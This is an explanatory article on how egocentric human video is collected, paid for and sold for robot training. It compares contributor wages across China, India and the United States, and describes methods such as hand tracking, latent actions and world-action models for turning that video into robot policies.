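Hub Labs sorts and censors footage after its contributors record it. Researchers at Ant Group, the Chinese company that runs the payment service Alipay, have moved much of this work onto the contributor's phone. *AoE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes their "always-on egocentric" system, in which the phone hangs from a magnetic neck mount and films from the breastbone. The mount and its fittings cost less than $20.

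The phone's camera runs continuously, but the app doesn't save everything. Small models on the phone look for hands and moving objects, and the app starts recording when it detects someone handling something. While recording, it plays a continuous sound to warn bystanders, which the wearer cannot mute. It deletes clips that are too short. Software hides faces and text before anything leaves the phone. The contributor must review the clips and approve them for upload, and can trim sensitive moments in the app's editor.

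After the upload, a vision-language model splits the video into single actions and labels them, and people check the splits and labels. Other software reconstructs the movements of the camera and hands. It discards clips in which a joint's speed is more than three standard deviations from normal, or in which the reconstruction is more than five pixels off from the video image. Staff manually inspect 5% of the results.

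AoE gives contributors more control than a system that collects everything first and deletes some of it later. But people may not tolerate it for long, because the phone makes a sound whenever its owner picks something up, and few families or colleagues will like that. Yang and colleagues say the system can handle thousands of phones at once, but their robot tests used only 200 human recordings per task.

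### Recorded, accepted and delivered hours

A company can count hours of video at three points. Recorded or uploaded hours include everything contributors film or send. Accepted hours have passed the platform's or buyer's quality check, and contributors get paid for them. Delivered hours are those the final customer takes. 易 found that these three totals often differ. In a trial of Mifeng's platform, the reporter recorded about 30 minutes of wiping tables and other chores, and Mifeng accepted a little over 20. A platform may reject footage because something blocked the lens or the contributor didn't finish the task.

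The customer can still reject a batch that passed the vendor's check if the tasks don't match the order or the hand movements are incomplete. By then the vendor has paid for the recording and processing. This risk helps explain why vendors charge so much more for an hour of video than the contributor receives, and why 易 warns against treating the whole difference as profit.

Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup founded by two former Meta researchers, says its contributors recorded more than a million hours in one month while its platform, Memories Upload, was still in testing. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports this figure and the company's goal of more than 10 million hours by March 2027. At Micro1's average of about 40 hours per person a month, a million hours would require 25,000 people. It is not known how much of the footage Memories.ai accepted or sold, so the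 large total may reveal little.

Memories.ai says its customers include robot developers and three of the five leading AI labs, none of which it will name. It sells them video along with descriptions of each action. Its software writes these descriptions and links each one to a moment in the recording, so a developer can search for someone gripping a cup without watching hours of coffee-making. Rick Zhuang of the chip company Nvidia, which works with Memories.ai, told Shao that people still need to review these labels when hands move subtly or objects hide one another.

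The companies' own totals therefore measure different things:

| Company | Its figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 37.5 million videos by October 2026 | Uploads |
| Memories.ai | Over 1 million hours in a month | Recorded hours |
| Micro1 | Over 160,000 hours a month | Footage received |
| Mifeng | Over 1 million hours by August 2026 | Hours "produced", possibly before a customer's check |
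| JD.com | 10 million hours within two years | A target |
| Build AI | 100,405 hours | Hours released in Egocentric-100K |
| Hub Labs | 10,124 hours | Hours released after all nine stages |

Outsiders can download and check only the two releases in the table's last rows, which are also the smallest collections with totals in hours. Mifeng's and Memories.ai's totals may be accurate, but they don't show which company owns more useful data.

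The market's value is just as uncertain. Analysts at the Chinese brokerage Zheshang Securities expect the market for collecting robot data to grow about eightyfold, from 2.1 billion yuan in 2026 to 174.1 billion in 2030, with egocentric data making up more than half. 易 points out that the forecast assumes a huge rise in demand and that nobody has authoritative figures even for current sales of egocentric data.

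### Wrist cameras, motion sensors and screen recordings

Head cameras miss a good deal. One on Zhang's forehead records the cloth moving under her fingers but not how hard she presses. Companies therefore also buy other records of people at work. A wrist camera can show exactly when a finger touches an object, and Memories.ai's 45-gram camera clips to a mount on the wrist, head or chest. Mifeng's equipment adds wrist cameras and sensors for touch and force, according to 张, and two vendors in Guangdong told Rest of World that they fit factory workers with wrist sensors that track hand movements. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) describes workers at a Shanghai robotics startup who spend their days in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons to produce movement data. Companies also pay people to record their screens while they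 fill in forms or edit spreadsheets, and developers use the recordings to train software agents, programs that operate a computer on a user's behalf. These recordings avoid the main weakness of egocentric video because the recording software can log every click and key press, and an agent can repeat them exactly.

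## What are contributors paid, and what do they keep?

Zhang, the seamstress, earns an extra 10 yuan (about $1.50) for every hour she wears the factory's camera, 易 reports. She sews as before, although the headset tires her after a while. Elsewhere, pay ranges from a carton of mango drink to more than $40 an hour. These rates are hard to compare because some companies pay for time at work and others only for the video they accept.

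### Hourly, daily and monthly wages

An employer who pays by the hour still pays when a blocked lens spoils the video. Robot makers offer some of the highest wages. In 2024 Tesla was hiring people at $48 an hour to train its humanoid robot, according to *Tesla is hiring workers for $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits* (Rogelberg, 2024). Figure's job advert *Helix Data Creator* offers at least $30 an hour for a one-month contract in San Jose, California. The recruit wears sensors and has to stand for eight or more hours a day. Both jobs involve more equipment than a phone on a head strap. For ordinary first-person video, an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis told Yang that pay ranges from $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region.

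Chinese data companies often pay by the day or month and set a quota of hours of accepted video. Several collectors describe this arrangement in 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026), a set of interviews on a Chinese technology site. Xiao Sun, a 22-year-old in Shanxi province who did housework with a gripper in each hand, earned 120 yuan for an eight-hour day shift, or 15 yuan an hour. Each shift had to produce at least three accepted hours, and Xiao Sun left after a month. Li Zhe in Guangzhou first earned 100 yuan a day for washing dishes and moving tea sets, then 150 yuan a day for labelling parcels while wearing a heavy glove linked to the headset.

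Xiao Ran in Chongqing has better terms. The job is full-time, done at home with a head camera, and pays about 5,000 yuan a month including bonuses, plus social insurance. The company expects three to four hours of accepted video a day, so the pay works out to roughly 50 to 75 yuan per accepted hour over 22 to 26 working days a month. Part-timers get about 20 yuan an hour for the same kind of task.

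An hourly wage protects contributors less when they have no written contract. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) describes how the staffing company Instawork recruited stallholders and tailors at a market in Bengaluru in May 2026. The company offered them 300 rupees an hour for five hours a day, but within days most were getting 200, and some had heard that the rate would fall to 100. Nobody had warned them or given them a contract. Nagraj, a grocer, had worn the camera for five days but received only two days' pay. Instawork told Kava that all contributors review the rate before they accept work, but the people she interviewed disputed this.

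Instawork also advertised a salary of 25,000 rupees a month in Bengaluru for performing scripted tasks in a rented kitchen. A market vendor who recorded five hours a day for 26 days at the reduced rate would earn 26,000 rupees and could still run a shop. But the vendor is not guaranteed 26 days of recording.

### Payment for accepted footage

People who record through an app usually earn money only for video the company accepts. "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" Sriramyachandra asked AFP (*The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Gao, the mother in Shandong, earns 20 yuan ($3) an hour, according to Rest of World.

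Instawork pays much more in Los Angeles. It was to pay Salvador Arciga $80 for two hours of footage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026). He had to describe what he was doing as he cleaned his kitchen, in recordings of two to 15 minutes each. Azzam and Samra Ahmed, a couple in Pasadena, had each earned $1,200 from another company, Sunain, the newspaper reported. Reviewers had rejected one of their cooking videos because steam hid the food, so the Ahmeds stopped cooking steamy dishes.

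Such rejections are common. The founder of Objectways told Yang that only about half of the footage his contractors submit is usable. Xiao Ran estimates that 70 to 80% of beginners' recordings are accepted, and nearly all of those from experienced people. Song Yu, who runs a collection team in Jiangsu province, told 钛媒体 that one wrong setting had made several hundred hours of footage worthless.

An hourly rate can be misleading when a company pays by the clip. In KAZU's radio interview *He filmed himself doing household tasks* (2026), Reece Rogers, a Wired journalist who spent a week recording chores, gave the example of a one-minute video at $20 an hour. He thought it might earn "a dollar or two", but it would earn 33 cents. To make a dollar, he would need three minutes of accepted video, plus time to prepare and upload it. AI Directory's *People filming chores to train home robots* summarises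 Wired's test of several platforms, in which the reporter earned 55 cents from Luel for a short approved video, $1 from Kled after 100 uploads, and about $20 from Waffle Video for many short clips.

### Payment to the employer

Factory workers may get no share when a data supplier pays the factory, as Carson Lin does in Dongguan. The Indian staffing firm Awign offers to pay businesses for every recorded hour and presents this as an "additional revenue stream". The employer then decides whether to share the money with the people wearing the cameras.

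Some factories accept services instead of money. The Indian startup Egolab.AI offered them free reports on how their workers spent their time, according to The Wire's *Told to Train AI Models, Indian Workers Fought Back*. Workers at two garment factories near Delhi wore its cameras for about two weeks in March and April 2026, and each received a carton of mango drink as compensation.

Pay is less clear in Karur, where Objectways films textile workers. In the video report *The Indians Training AI For The World*, a factory representative says the factory pays nothing extra for recording. Objectways' founder says in the same video that anyone who records gets $3 to $5 an hour, and that a factory worker can take home about 2,500 rupees for eight hours on top of salary. Both could be right if Objectways pays the workers directly, but no factory worker in the video mentions such a payment. NPR's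 *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reports that some Indian workers earn an hourly fee for the data, while many others apparently just have to record.

A household can also get free services for letting a company film there. A writer for The Free Press had two cleaners scrub a Brooklyn apartment for two hours while a private chef cooked branzino for lunch, all at no charge. The cleaners and the chef wore cameras on their baseball hats.

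| Payer and work | Place and date | Payment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instawork, chores at home | Los Angeles, early 2026 | $80 for two hours of footage | Los Angeles Times |
| Figure, wearing sensors | San Jose, undated | From $30 an hour worked | Figure |
| Objectways, recording | United States, May 2026 | $15 to $20 an hour | *The Indians Training AI For The World* |
| Objectways, chores at home | Chennai, May 2026 | 250 rupees (just over $2) an hour | Hürriyet Daily News |
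| Instawork, usual market work | Bengaluru, May and June 2026 | 300 rupees an hour, later 200 | Kava |
| Mifeng, chores | China, October 2026 | 20 yuan ($3) per accepted hour, plus bonuses | 易 |
| Garment factory, usual shift | China, 2026 | 10 yuan ($1.50) an hour on top of wages | 易 |
| Egolab.AI trial, usual shift | Near Delhi, March and April 2026 | A mango drink | The Wire |

### How the rates compare with local wages

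Arciga's $40 per hour of footage was more than twice the Los Angeles minimum wage, then $17.87 an hour. He would earn more than the minimum wage if his two hours of footage took him less than about four and a half hours to produce.

Sriramyachandra's rate is low by American standards but high compared with Indian factory wages. After a pay rise in April 2026, tailors at one of the factories near Delhi earned 18,500 rupees a month, or about 89 rupees an hour if they work 26 eight-hour days. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in Karur and has worn a camera there, makes $90 a month, or about 40 cents an hour. Even if Objectways rejected half of Sriramyachandra's footage, she would make 125 rupees per recorded hour. However, the tailors are paid for the whole shift, while her income depends on what clients order.

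Objectways' founder told Yang that American contributors can earn up to three times as much as those in India or Vietnam. The table suggests that the difference can be larger. Some of the company's customers are willing to pay more for video filmed in American kitchens, and most of its customers are in the United States and expect to sell their first robots there.

### What a Mifeng contributor takes home

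In August 2026, Mifeng staff told journalists that the company's new platform would pay 45 yuan an hour. 易 tried the platform in October and found that 45 yuan was the top rate. The base rate is 20 yuan per hour of accepted footage, and a daily bonus adds 0, 20, 23 or 25 yuan an hour, depending on how much accepted footage the contributor has produced that day. Contributors also rent the recording device for 19 yuan a day during the promotion and about 39 yuan otherwise.

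Suppose someone records for four hours and Mifeng accepts three of those hours. At the base rate, the contributor earns 60 yuan, pays 19 in rent and keeps 41. That is 10.25 yuan per recorded hour, almost the same as Zhang's factory bonus, but Zhang pays no rent and gets the bonus on top of her wage.

| Rate per accepted hour | Daily rent | Earned for three accepted hours | Kept after rent | Kept per recorded hour |
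|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 yuan | 19 yuan | 60 yuan | 41 yuan | 10.25 yuan |
| 20 yuan | 39 yuan | 60 yuan | 21 yuan | 5.25 yuan |
| 45 yuan | 19 yuan | 135 yuan | 116 yuan | 29 yuan |
| 45 yuan | 39 yuan | 135 yuan | 96 yuan | 24 yuan |

The last two rows assume that three accepted hours are enough for the top bonus, which they may not be. All four rows leave out the time spent tidying the room, charging the device, reading instructions and uploading. A fuller calculation works for any of these platforms:

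Take-home pay per hour = (rate × accepted hours + bonuses − rent and other costs) ÷ (recording time + unpaid time)

Recording time includes every rejected take. If the contributor in the first row also spends an hour preparing, the 41 yuan covers five hours, and take-home pay drops to 8.20 yuan an hour.

Occasional users do worse because the minimum rental is a week. A week costs 133 yuan at the promotional rent, which takes nearly seven accepted hours to earn back at the base rate. At 39 yuan a day, the week costs 273 yuan and takes almost 14 accepted hours. Someone who followed the four-hour routine on only three days would have nine accepted hours, worth 180 yuan before bonuses. They would keep 47 yuan at the lower rent and lose 93 yuan at the higher one. 易 earned less than 10 yuan from a half-hour test, about half of one day's promotional rent.

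### Who gets the rest of the money?

Chinese vendors charge 100 to 300 yuan for an hour of data gathered without a robot. Mifeng's base rate of 20 yuan would be 7 to 20% of that, and its top rate would be 15 to 45%. Mifeng's own prices may differ from these market prices.

A vendor that employs people by the shift pays more for labour than such rates suggest. Collectors in China cost 21 to 26 yuan per hour of their shift, according to insidecm's newsletter article *What a robot hour actually costs*. Converting this to a cost per usable hour requires knowing how much usable data a shift produces, as the article notes. As a rough guide, if an eight-hour shift yields Li Zhe's three or four accepted hours a day, labour costs between 42 and 69 yuan per accepted hour, excluding the cost of cameras and of checking the video.

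Preparing footage may cost far more than recording it. An unnamed industry expert told the publication ChinaTalk that capturing an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan and preparing it for robot training costs 500 to 700 yuan, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). A vendor that paid for both and sold the hour for 300 yuan would lose at least 300 yuan.

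These figures most likely describe different products. The lower sale prices make sense for bulk video with little processing. ChinaTalk's expert was probably thinking of footage made to order, since the same report describes buyers who specify the lighting, the background and particular movements. Costs also vary greatly with how a vendor labels the video. Automated labelling in the ZEGO web-video project cost about $2.36 (16 yuan) an hour. Ego4D's labelling took 68 hours of work per hour of video, which would cost more than 1,000 yuan even at Xiao Sun's pay.

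The customer may also do the preparation. A robot maker could buy plain video for 200 yuan an hour and spend another 600 reconstructing the hands and labelling the actions. Both figures would then be correct, and the vendor would still make money.

Vendors can also cover their costs by selling the same footage to several customers. A vendor that spent 700 yuan on an hour of footage could sell it to four customers at 200 yuan each and make 100 yuan. But ChinaTalk reported that exclusive terms may prevent vendors from reselling tailored footage, and that vendors have little bargaining power. The vendors with the highest costs may therefore have to recover them from a single buyer.

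None of this gives a reliable profit margin. The preparation estimate comes from one anonymous expert, and 易's prices are market ranges. One data company told 易 that it broke even in 2025 but provided no accounts.

### What Index's $15 million hides

Figure collects video for its own robots, so it has no sale price to compare with its payments. By August 2026 it had paid Index contributors $15 million, or about 94 cents for each of their 16 million videos.

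We can't tell whether 94 cents a video is good pay without knowing how long the videos are. It would be $28 an hour for two-minute clips and less than $6 an hour for ten-minute ones. Figure's upload rate gives a rough lower limit on the average pay per hour of video. If contributors had uploaded 43,200 hours a day, the rate at launch, for the previous four months, they would have sent in about 5.2 million hours and earned about $2.90 for each. The app presumably started with fewer users and grew, so the true total was probably smaller and the average pay per hour higher.

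The average also combines accepted videos with rejected ones, and contributors in rich countries with those in poor ones. It may include people who travelled to a customer's home and helped with the chores. Earnings per person are just as uncertain. Over four months, $15 million would be about $340 for each of the 44,000 people who used the app each week, or $57 for each of the 264,000 downloads.

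Figure has promised to spend more than $1 billion on data and computing over the following 12 months. It has not said how much of that will go to contributors.

### Why folding clothes gets cheaper

Contributors are paid by the hour, even though footage of the same chore in the same room soon offers little that is new. Xiao Ran may have to make a bed 50 times to fill a day's quota. Li Zhongyu, a robotics researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that a video repeated 100,000 times adds almost no useful information, even if it counts as 100,000 hours.

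Vendors can add some variety cheaply. Objectways changes the wallpaper in its model apartment after several thousand hours of filming, though this doesn't vary how people fold a towel. Shawn Shen of Memories.ai told Shao that two people making coffee in different kitchens can both provide useful footage. An ordinary home can therefore be valuable to a company that has never filmed there.

Footage of common chores is also easy to supply, since almost anyone with a phone can record it. 易 expects its price to fall as more people do, and the price of footage of complex work and rare settings, and of recordings of touch, to hold up better. Shen says customers increasingly want a wider range of workplaces, tasks and camera angles.

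There is little evidence so far that workers with rare skills are paid more. Zhang, who sews for a living, gets 10 yuan an hour for recording, half of what Mifeng pays someone to wipe a table. The factory can offer so little because she is already at work and needs no extra time to record. Li Zhe's raise for labelling parcels is the clearest case of better pay for harder footage, but it was more for wearing an uncomfortable glove than for having a rare skill. In December 2026, the *AI Video Evaluator* page on the job board AITraining.jobs listed typical pay for robot-data roles as $12 to $75 an hour, with a median of $14. The top of that range may go to specialists, or to people who do other kinds of work with the data.

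### Market forecasts

Forecasters expect companies to spend far more on data, but their figures are hard to reconcile. GII Research, which sells market reports, puts the Chinese market for embodied AI data at 500 million yuan in 2025. Zheshang Securities expects the market for collecting such data to grow ninefold in 2027, to 19.3 billion yuan, and forecasts 102.8 billion yuan (about $15 billion) for egocentric data alone in 2030. The Los Angeles Times quotes a forecast of $17 billion that year for the entire global data collection and labelling market, which also includes text, speech and pictures.

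A bigger market will not necessarily mean better pay. Zheshang assumes in its forecast that the price of collecting data will keep falling. The Wire cites an estimate that robotics laboratories may spend over $1.5 billion in three years on 100 million to one billion hours of footage. If they spent $1.5 billion, they would pay $15 an hour for the smaller amount and $1.50 for the larger. At $1.50, a laboratory would pay less for an hour of finished footage than Objectways now pays Sriramyachandra to record one.

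## How can a robot learn from a video of human hands?

Sriramyachandra's video of slicing mangoes contains no motor commands for a robot to copy, so a developer who wants to train on it has to find something else for the model to learn.

Her hand also differs from the robot's. The five-fingered Sharpa robot hand can move in 22 independent ways and the three-fingered hand on Unitree's G1 robot in seven, while a simple gripper can only open and close. Researchers call such differences between human and robot bodies the embodiment gap. The robot's camera also usually sits at a different height and angle from hers, and its footage shows metal fingers instead of human skin.

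Her video also doesn't show how much force she uses. A full cup and an empty one can look the same from outside, but the full one needs a firmer grip.

Researchers train robots on video of human hands in four main ways. They use it to train the robot's vision, treat the tracked motion of the hand as the robot's action, infer hidden action codes from the changes between frames, or train a model to predict future video together with actions. Nearly all of these methods still need some robot data at the end of training.

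### Training the robot's vision

In 2022 researchers used human video mainly to help robots see. In *R3M*, Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained a network on Ego4D to turn each image into an embedding. They trained it to give similar embeddings to frames close together in time, and different ones to frames far apart or from different videos. The embeddings also had to help a second network judge whether a written description matched the action in the video. A penalty kept the embeddings compact so that the network would drop details such as the background.

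Nair and colleagues then froze the network and trained a small policy on robot demonstrations, using the embeddings as the policy's visual input. A robot arm in a cluttered apartment learned tasks such as putting lettuce in a pan and folding a towel from 20 demonstrations each. It succeeded in more than half of its attempts on average.

Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used a simpler training target in *Real-World Robot Learning with Masked Visual Pre-training*. Their method, MVP, trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image. They trained the network on 4.5 million images from the internet and from egocentric video, then froze it and trained a separate control module, much as Nair and colleagues had done.

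Neither method produced a set of visual features that suited every robot. *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) compared several sets of features on 17 simulated tasks. R3M reached 73% success on tasks for a dexterous hand, while CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, reached 47%. When a robot had to find a named object in a house, CLIP reached 57% and R3M 23%. Majumdar and colleagues also trained their own model, VC-1, on ordinary photographs and frames from more than 4,000 hours of egocentric video. It beat the best earlier model by 1.2% on average but did worse on some tasks, and adding more varied video did not improve results on every task.

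The main weakness of all three models is that they throw away the human's movements. They can help a policy recognise a cup, but the policy has to learn how to reach for it entirely from robot demonstrations.

### Using the hand's motion as the action

If a video shows the hand clearly enough, software can reconstruct it in three dimensions and record its path. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used 20,854 hours of first-person video to train a model to predict such paths.

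Their model is a vision-language-action model (VLA) with two main parts. A vision-language model, pretrained on images and text, takes in the camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the cup". A second network, the action expert, uses the first model's output to predict a short series of movements, called a chunk. Nvidia's GR00T N1, a 2025 model for humanoid robots, has a similar design.

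Developers commonly train the action expert by flow matching, in which they mix the correct movement with random noise and teach the network to find its way back. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from a research group at JD.com, gives a standard version. If y is the correct movement, ε is the noise and τ is a number between 0 and 1, the network receives

x = (1 − τ)ε + τy

and has to predict y − ε, the direction from the noise to the correct movement. On the robot, the network starts with pure noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until it arrives at a movement. This helps when a task has several right answers. People reach for a cup from the left or from the right, and a model trained to give one average answer might send the hand straight into the cup.

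#### A hand in 108 numbers

The model also needs a description of hand motion that works for both people and robots. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes each hand by six poses, one for the wrist and one for each fingertip. Each pose takes nine numbers, three for position and six for orientation, so two hands take 108 numbers per time step. The model predicts 32 steps at once, or 3,456 numbers.

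Yuan and colleagues describe the hand's orientation with six numbers. Three angles would be enough, but an angle can jump from 359 degrees to zero in the middle of a smooth turn, and networks have trouble learning such jumps. The six numbers come from a rotation matrix, a three-by-three grid whose columns show where the hand's three axes point. The third column can be calculated from the other two, so they leave it out.

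They measure the wrist's motion from the camera's point of view at the start of the chunk. Let p(t) be the wrist's position in the room at time t and W(t) its orientation. Let f(t) and F(t) be the position and orientation of a fingertip, and C the camera's orientation at the start. W, F and C are rotation matrices that convert directions into the room's coordinates, and a raised T marks the reverse conversion. The model's targets are then:

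- **Wrist displacement:** Cᵀ(p(t) − p(0))
- **Wrist rotation:** CᵀW(t)W(0)ᵀC
- **Fingertip position:** W(t)ᵀ(f(t) − p(t))
- **Fingertip orientation:** W(t)ᵀF(t)

Suppose the room's axes point east, north and up, and a woman faces east as she reaches for a cup. Her wrist moves 20 cm east, 5 cm north and 10 cm up, so p(t) − p(0) is (20, 5, 10). Her camera's axes point right, forward and up. In the room's coordinates, right is south, or (0, −1, 0), forward is east, or (1, 0, 0), and up is (0, 0, 1). These are the three rows of Cᵀ, and multiplying each by the displacement gives

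Cᵀ(20, 5, 10) = (−5, 20, 10).

From the camera's point of view, the wrist moved 5 cm left, 20 cm forward and 10 cm up.

A man facing north who reached the same way would move his wrist 5 cm west, 20 cm north and 10 cm up. His camera would give the same three numbers, so the model doesn't have to learn to reach east and north separately. The numbers also stay the same if the woman turns her head halfway through, because the formula keeps using the camera's starting orientation.

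The fingertip numbers are relative to the wrist. Once the woman's fingers close around the cup, these numbers barely change while her arm carries it across the table. The model can therefore learn the grip separately from the arm's path.

#### Fingertips or joint angles?

Zheng and colleagues instead describe the fingers with 22 joint angles of the Sharpa robot hand, which they compute from 21 points tracked on the human hand. This conversion is called retargeting. Software looks for angles that reproduce the human's pose without bending any robot joint beyond its limits.

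They compared this with two alternatives on five tasks, including sorting cards and picking up fruit with tongs. Models that had learned only the wrist's motion often gripped tools too weakly or closed the hand too soon. Fingertip poses, similar to EgoStudy's, helped on some tasks, but another network had to convert them into joint positions for the robot. Small errors in a pose could produce implausible joint positions, which made the hand lose its grip. Joint angles gave the most consistent results.

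This counts against the fingertip format, but the robot in the comparison had the same Sharpa hand that supplied the joint angles. A developer whose robot has a different hand might benefit less from joint angles. JD.com's researchers chose fingertip positions for their human video to avoid committing to one robot hand in advance.

The main weakness of both formats is that their labels are estimates, so the model learns any tracking error as if it were a real movement.

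Even with perfect tracking, the video would still show a human hand instead of a robot's. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* describes Phantom, a system that removes the person's arm from each frame and draws a robot in its place. This editing can accidentally alter the object or the spot where the fingers touch it. The survey also covers DexMachina, which trains a robot to make the object move as it did in the demonstration, using whatever finger movements suit the robot. The robot then has to find a good grip of its own instead of copying the human one.

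### Inferring hidden actions

*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes LAPA, a method that works without hand tracking. LAPA compares video frames to generate its own labels, called latent actions.

An encoder network compares two frames a short time apart and sums up the difference in a code. A decoder network then predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. The code consists of four symbols with eight possible values each, so there are only 8⁴ = 4,096 codes. That is far too few to describe a whole kitchen, which the earlier frame already shows, so the encoder learns to use the code for what changed. In robot videos, Ye and colleagues found one code that meant moving down and left and another that meant moving up a little.

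Once the encoder has labelled the videos, a vision-language model learns to predict the code from the current image and an instruction. The codes are not robot commands, so Ye and colleagues replace the model's output layer with a new one and train it on robot demonstrations, 150 for each of their real-world tasks.

They pretrained one version on 220,000 clips of people handling everyday objects and tested it on three tasks with a real robot arm. It scored 34.0% on average, compared with 21.2% for the same model without this pretraining. OpenVLA, a model of similar size pretrained on a large set of robot demonstrations, scored 30.8%. Each score comes from 54 trials, so the lead over OpenVLA is fewer than two trials. The lead over the model without this pretraining is about seven trials, which is better evidence that the codes help.

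Another way to label video is to train a network to guess real robot commands from pairs of frames. Ye and colleagues also tried this. They pretrained on real robot videos and tested on familiar block-pushing tasks in a simulator. Guessed commands raised the success rate only from 15.6% to 18.0%, while hidden codes raised it to 33.6%. The margins of error are wide, but the result makes sense, because a network that has learned one robot's commands may guess badly in unfamiliar surroundings.

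LAPA's main weakness is that its codes capture any change in the picture, whether or not that change is useful to a robot. Some of the codes it learned from human video represented changes in the camera's viewpoint. This is a serious problem for egocentric video because the camera can move with the wearer's head, so the code for lifting a cup might partly represent a head movement.

The codes are also coarse. In a pick-and-place task, a version of LAPA pretrained on robot videos reached the object in 83% of trials, compared with 67% for OpenVLA, but it completed the task less often, mostly because it closed the gripper too early. *From Video to Control* (2026) notes that the robot never uses the codes when it runs, so some of what the model learned about them may fit the robot's real movements poorly and need more training to correct.

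Later projects have tried to make the codes more useful. According to *JoyAI-RA 0.5*, models such as GR00T N1 use latent actions to relate the movements of different bodies. *ReLAP* (2026) trains on chains of actions, in which the predicted result of one action becomes the starting point for the next. Most earlier methods scored each change separately, so small errors could build up over a longer movement without affecting the training score.

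JD.com's system combines latent actions with hand tracking. It uses tracked motion when the tracking looks reliable, and latent actions when the hands are missing or the tracking is doubtful. The researchers tested each part by removing it and scoring the robot's task progress out of 100. Without latent-action pretraining, the average score in unfamiliar conditions fell from 75.5 to 46.8. Without a shared format for human and robot movements, the score in familiar conditions fell from 92.0 to 85.7, with the biggest losses on precise tasks.

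The drop to 46.8 probably overstates the value of the codes, because the researchers had swapped in an off-the-shelf video model that also lacked their video pretraining. In a narrower comparison, they trained the same video model with and without the latent action codes, and the codes raised its score on familiar desk tasks from 87.3 to 92.1.

### Predicting future video together with actions

A VLA starts with knowledge learned from images and text. A world-action model, or WAM, builds on a video model, which has already learned a good deal about how things move. During training, the WAM learns to predict both the robot's next movements and what the camera will see as a result. For a clip of someone lifting a cup, it has to predict images of the cup leaving the table.

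Some systems generate a video of the future, then work out which actions would bring it about. Generating video takes time, which can make the robot slow to respond, and the method fails if the video is wrong. Ye and colleagues found that UniPi, a system of this kind, often generated incorrect plans for longer tasks.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, link a video network and an action network so that the robot doesn't have to generate any video while it works. In training, the action network predicts 32 steps of movement and the video network predicts four future images covering the same period. The training minimises

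total error = action error + λ × video error,

where λ sets how much the video counts. The video network can use the action network's information about the planned movement, but the action network cannot see the future images. Since it never depends on them, the developers can leave them out when the robot runs and calculate only the movements.

A WAM can in principle learn from any video, because the next frames show whether its prediction was right. But adding human video without hand labels raised GigaWorld-Policy-0.6's average progress on four real tasks only from 69.4% to 70.5%. GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 therefore also trains on tracked hand motion, converted into 20 joint angles of a robot hand, which exposes it to the same tracking errors as a VLA.

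JD.com's researchers benefited more from video without hand labels, possibly because they used latent actions. A still image of a cup doesn't show whether someone will lift it, push it or leave it alone. A latent action specifies which outcome the video model should predict.

A WAM also has to predict what human hands will look like, which Yuan and colleagues suspect may use up capacity on details that don't matter to a robot.

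### From a lifted cup to a robot's attempt

A contributor might film herself lifting a white cup from her kitchen table. EgoScale's training process, with some labelling steps from the other projects, shows how her clip could help a robot learn to lift a cup and where mistakes can occur.

Camera-tracking software follows fixed details of the room, such as the corner of a tile, to work out how the wearer's head moved. With only one camera, it can confuse a small head movement past nearby objects with a larger one past objects further away. If it misjudges a turn of the head by two degrees while the hand is 50 cm from the camera, it places the wrist about 1.7 cm from its true position.

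**Hand tracking.** Other software estimates the positions of 21 points on the hand relative to the camera. Combining these with the camera's path gives the hand's path through the room, but errors in both carry over into the result. The grasp is particularly hard to track because the cup hides the fingertips just as they touch it, so the software has to estimate their positions without seeing them when precision matters most. JD.com's system gives each trajectory a confidence score based partly on how visible the hand is and how smoothly it moves.

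The developers cut the recording into clips, each with a caption describing the action, such as "the right hand lifts the white cup from the table". If the clip starts too late, it leaves out the hand reaching for the cup. If the caption names the wrong hand, the model learns to associate "right" with a movement of the left hand.

Filtering then removes clips with poor images or tracking. Yuan and colleagues kept about 1,850 of roughly 18,000 hours of raw human video. Much of the footage that a platform pays for may therefore never be used to train a model.

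**Pretraining.** The cup clip now has images, a caption and a list of hand movements. The model receives the caption and an image from the start of the lift, and learns to predict how the hand will move. It normally also receives the robot's joint positions. A human video doesn't have these, so Zheng and colleagues fill that input with a placeholder.

The researchers accept that many labels are noisy and rely on the quantity and variety of the footage to make up for it. They also add 829 hours from EgoDex, a collection recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks hands more accurately. Random errors may largely cancel out over thousands of clips. But if the software consistently places hidden fingers too far from the cup, more clips labeled by the same software will repeat the mistake.

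So far the model has learned how a person lifts a cup, but it has never controlled a robot. In the next stage, which Zheng and colleagues call mid-training, people and a teleoperated robot perform similar tasks at matching tables, with their cameras in the same positions. The people wear gloves and wrist trackers like those used to steer the robot. Training on both sets of demonstrations lets the model connect a human grip with the robot's equivalent. This footage has to come from a laboratory because contributors at home have neither the gloves nor a matching robot.

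**Post-training.** Finally, the model trains on robot demonstrations of the job it will do. It also picks up the habits of the people who control the robot in those demonstrations. GigaWorld's developers note that people move robot hands slowly to keep control and protect the hardware, and that policies trained on their demonstrations become slow too. The developers counter this by skipping frames, so that the same number of steps covers more of the task.

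EgoScale's robot data is a tiny fraction of its human data:

| Stage | Training data | Amount | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Egocentric video with estimated hand motion | 20,854 hours | 100,000 |
| Mid-training | Matched demonstrations of 344 tabletop tasks | About 50 hours by people, 4 by the robot | 50,000 |
| Post-training | Robot demonstrations of the target task | Usually 100 demonstrations | 10,000 |

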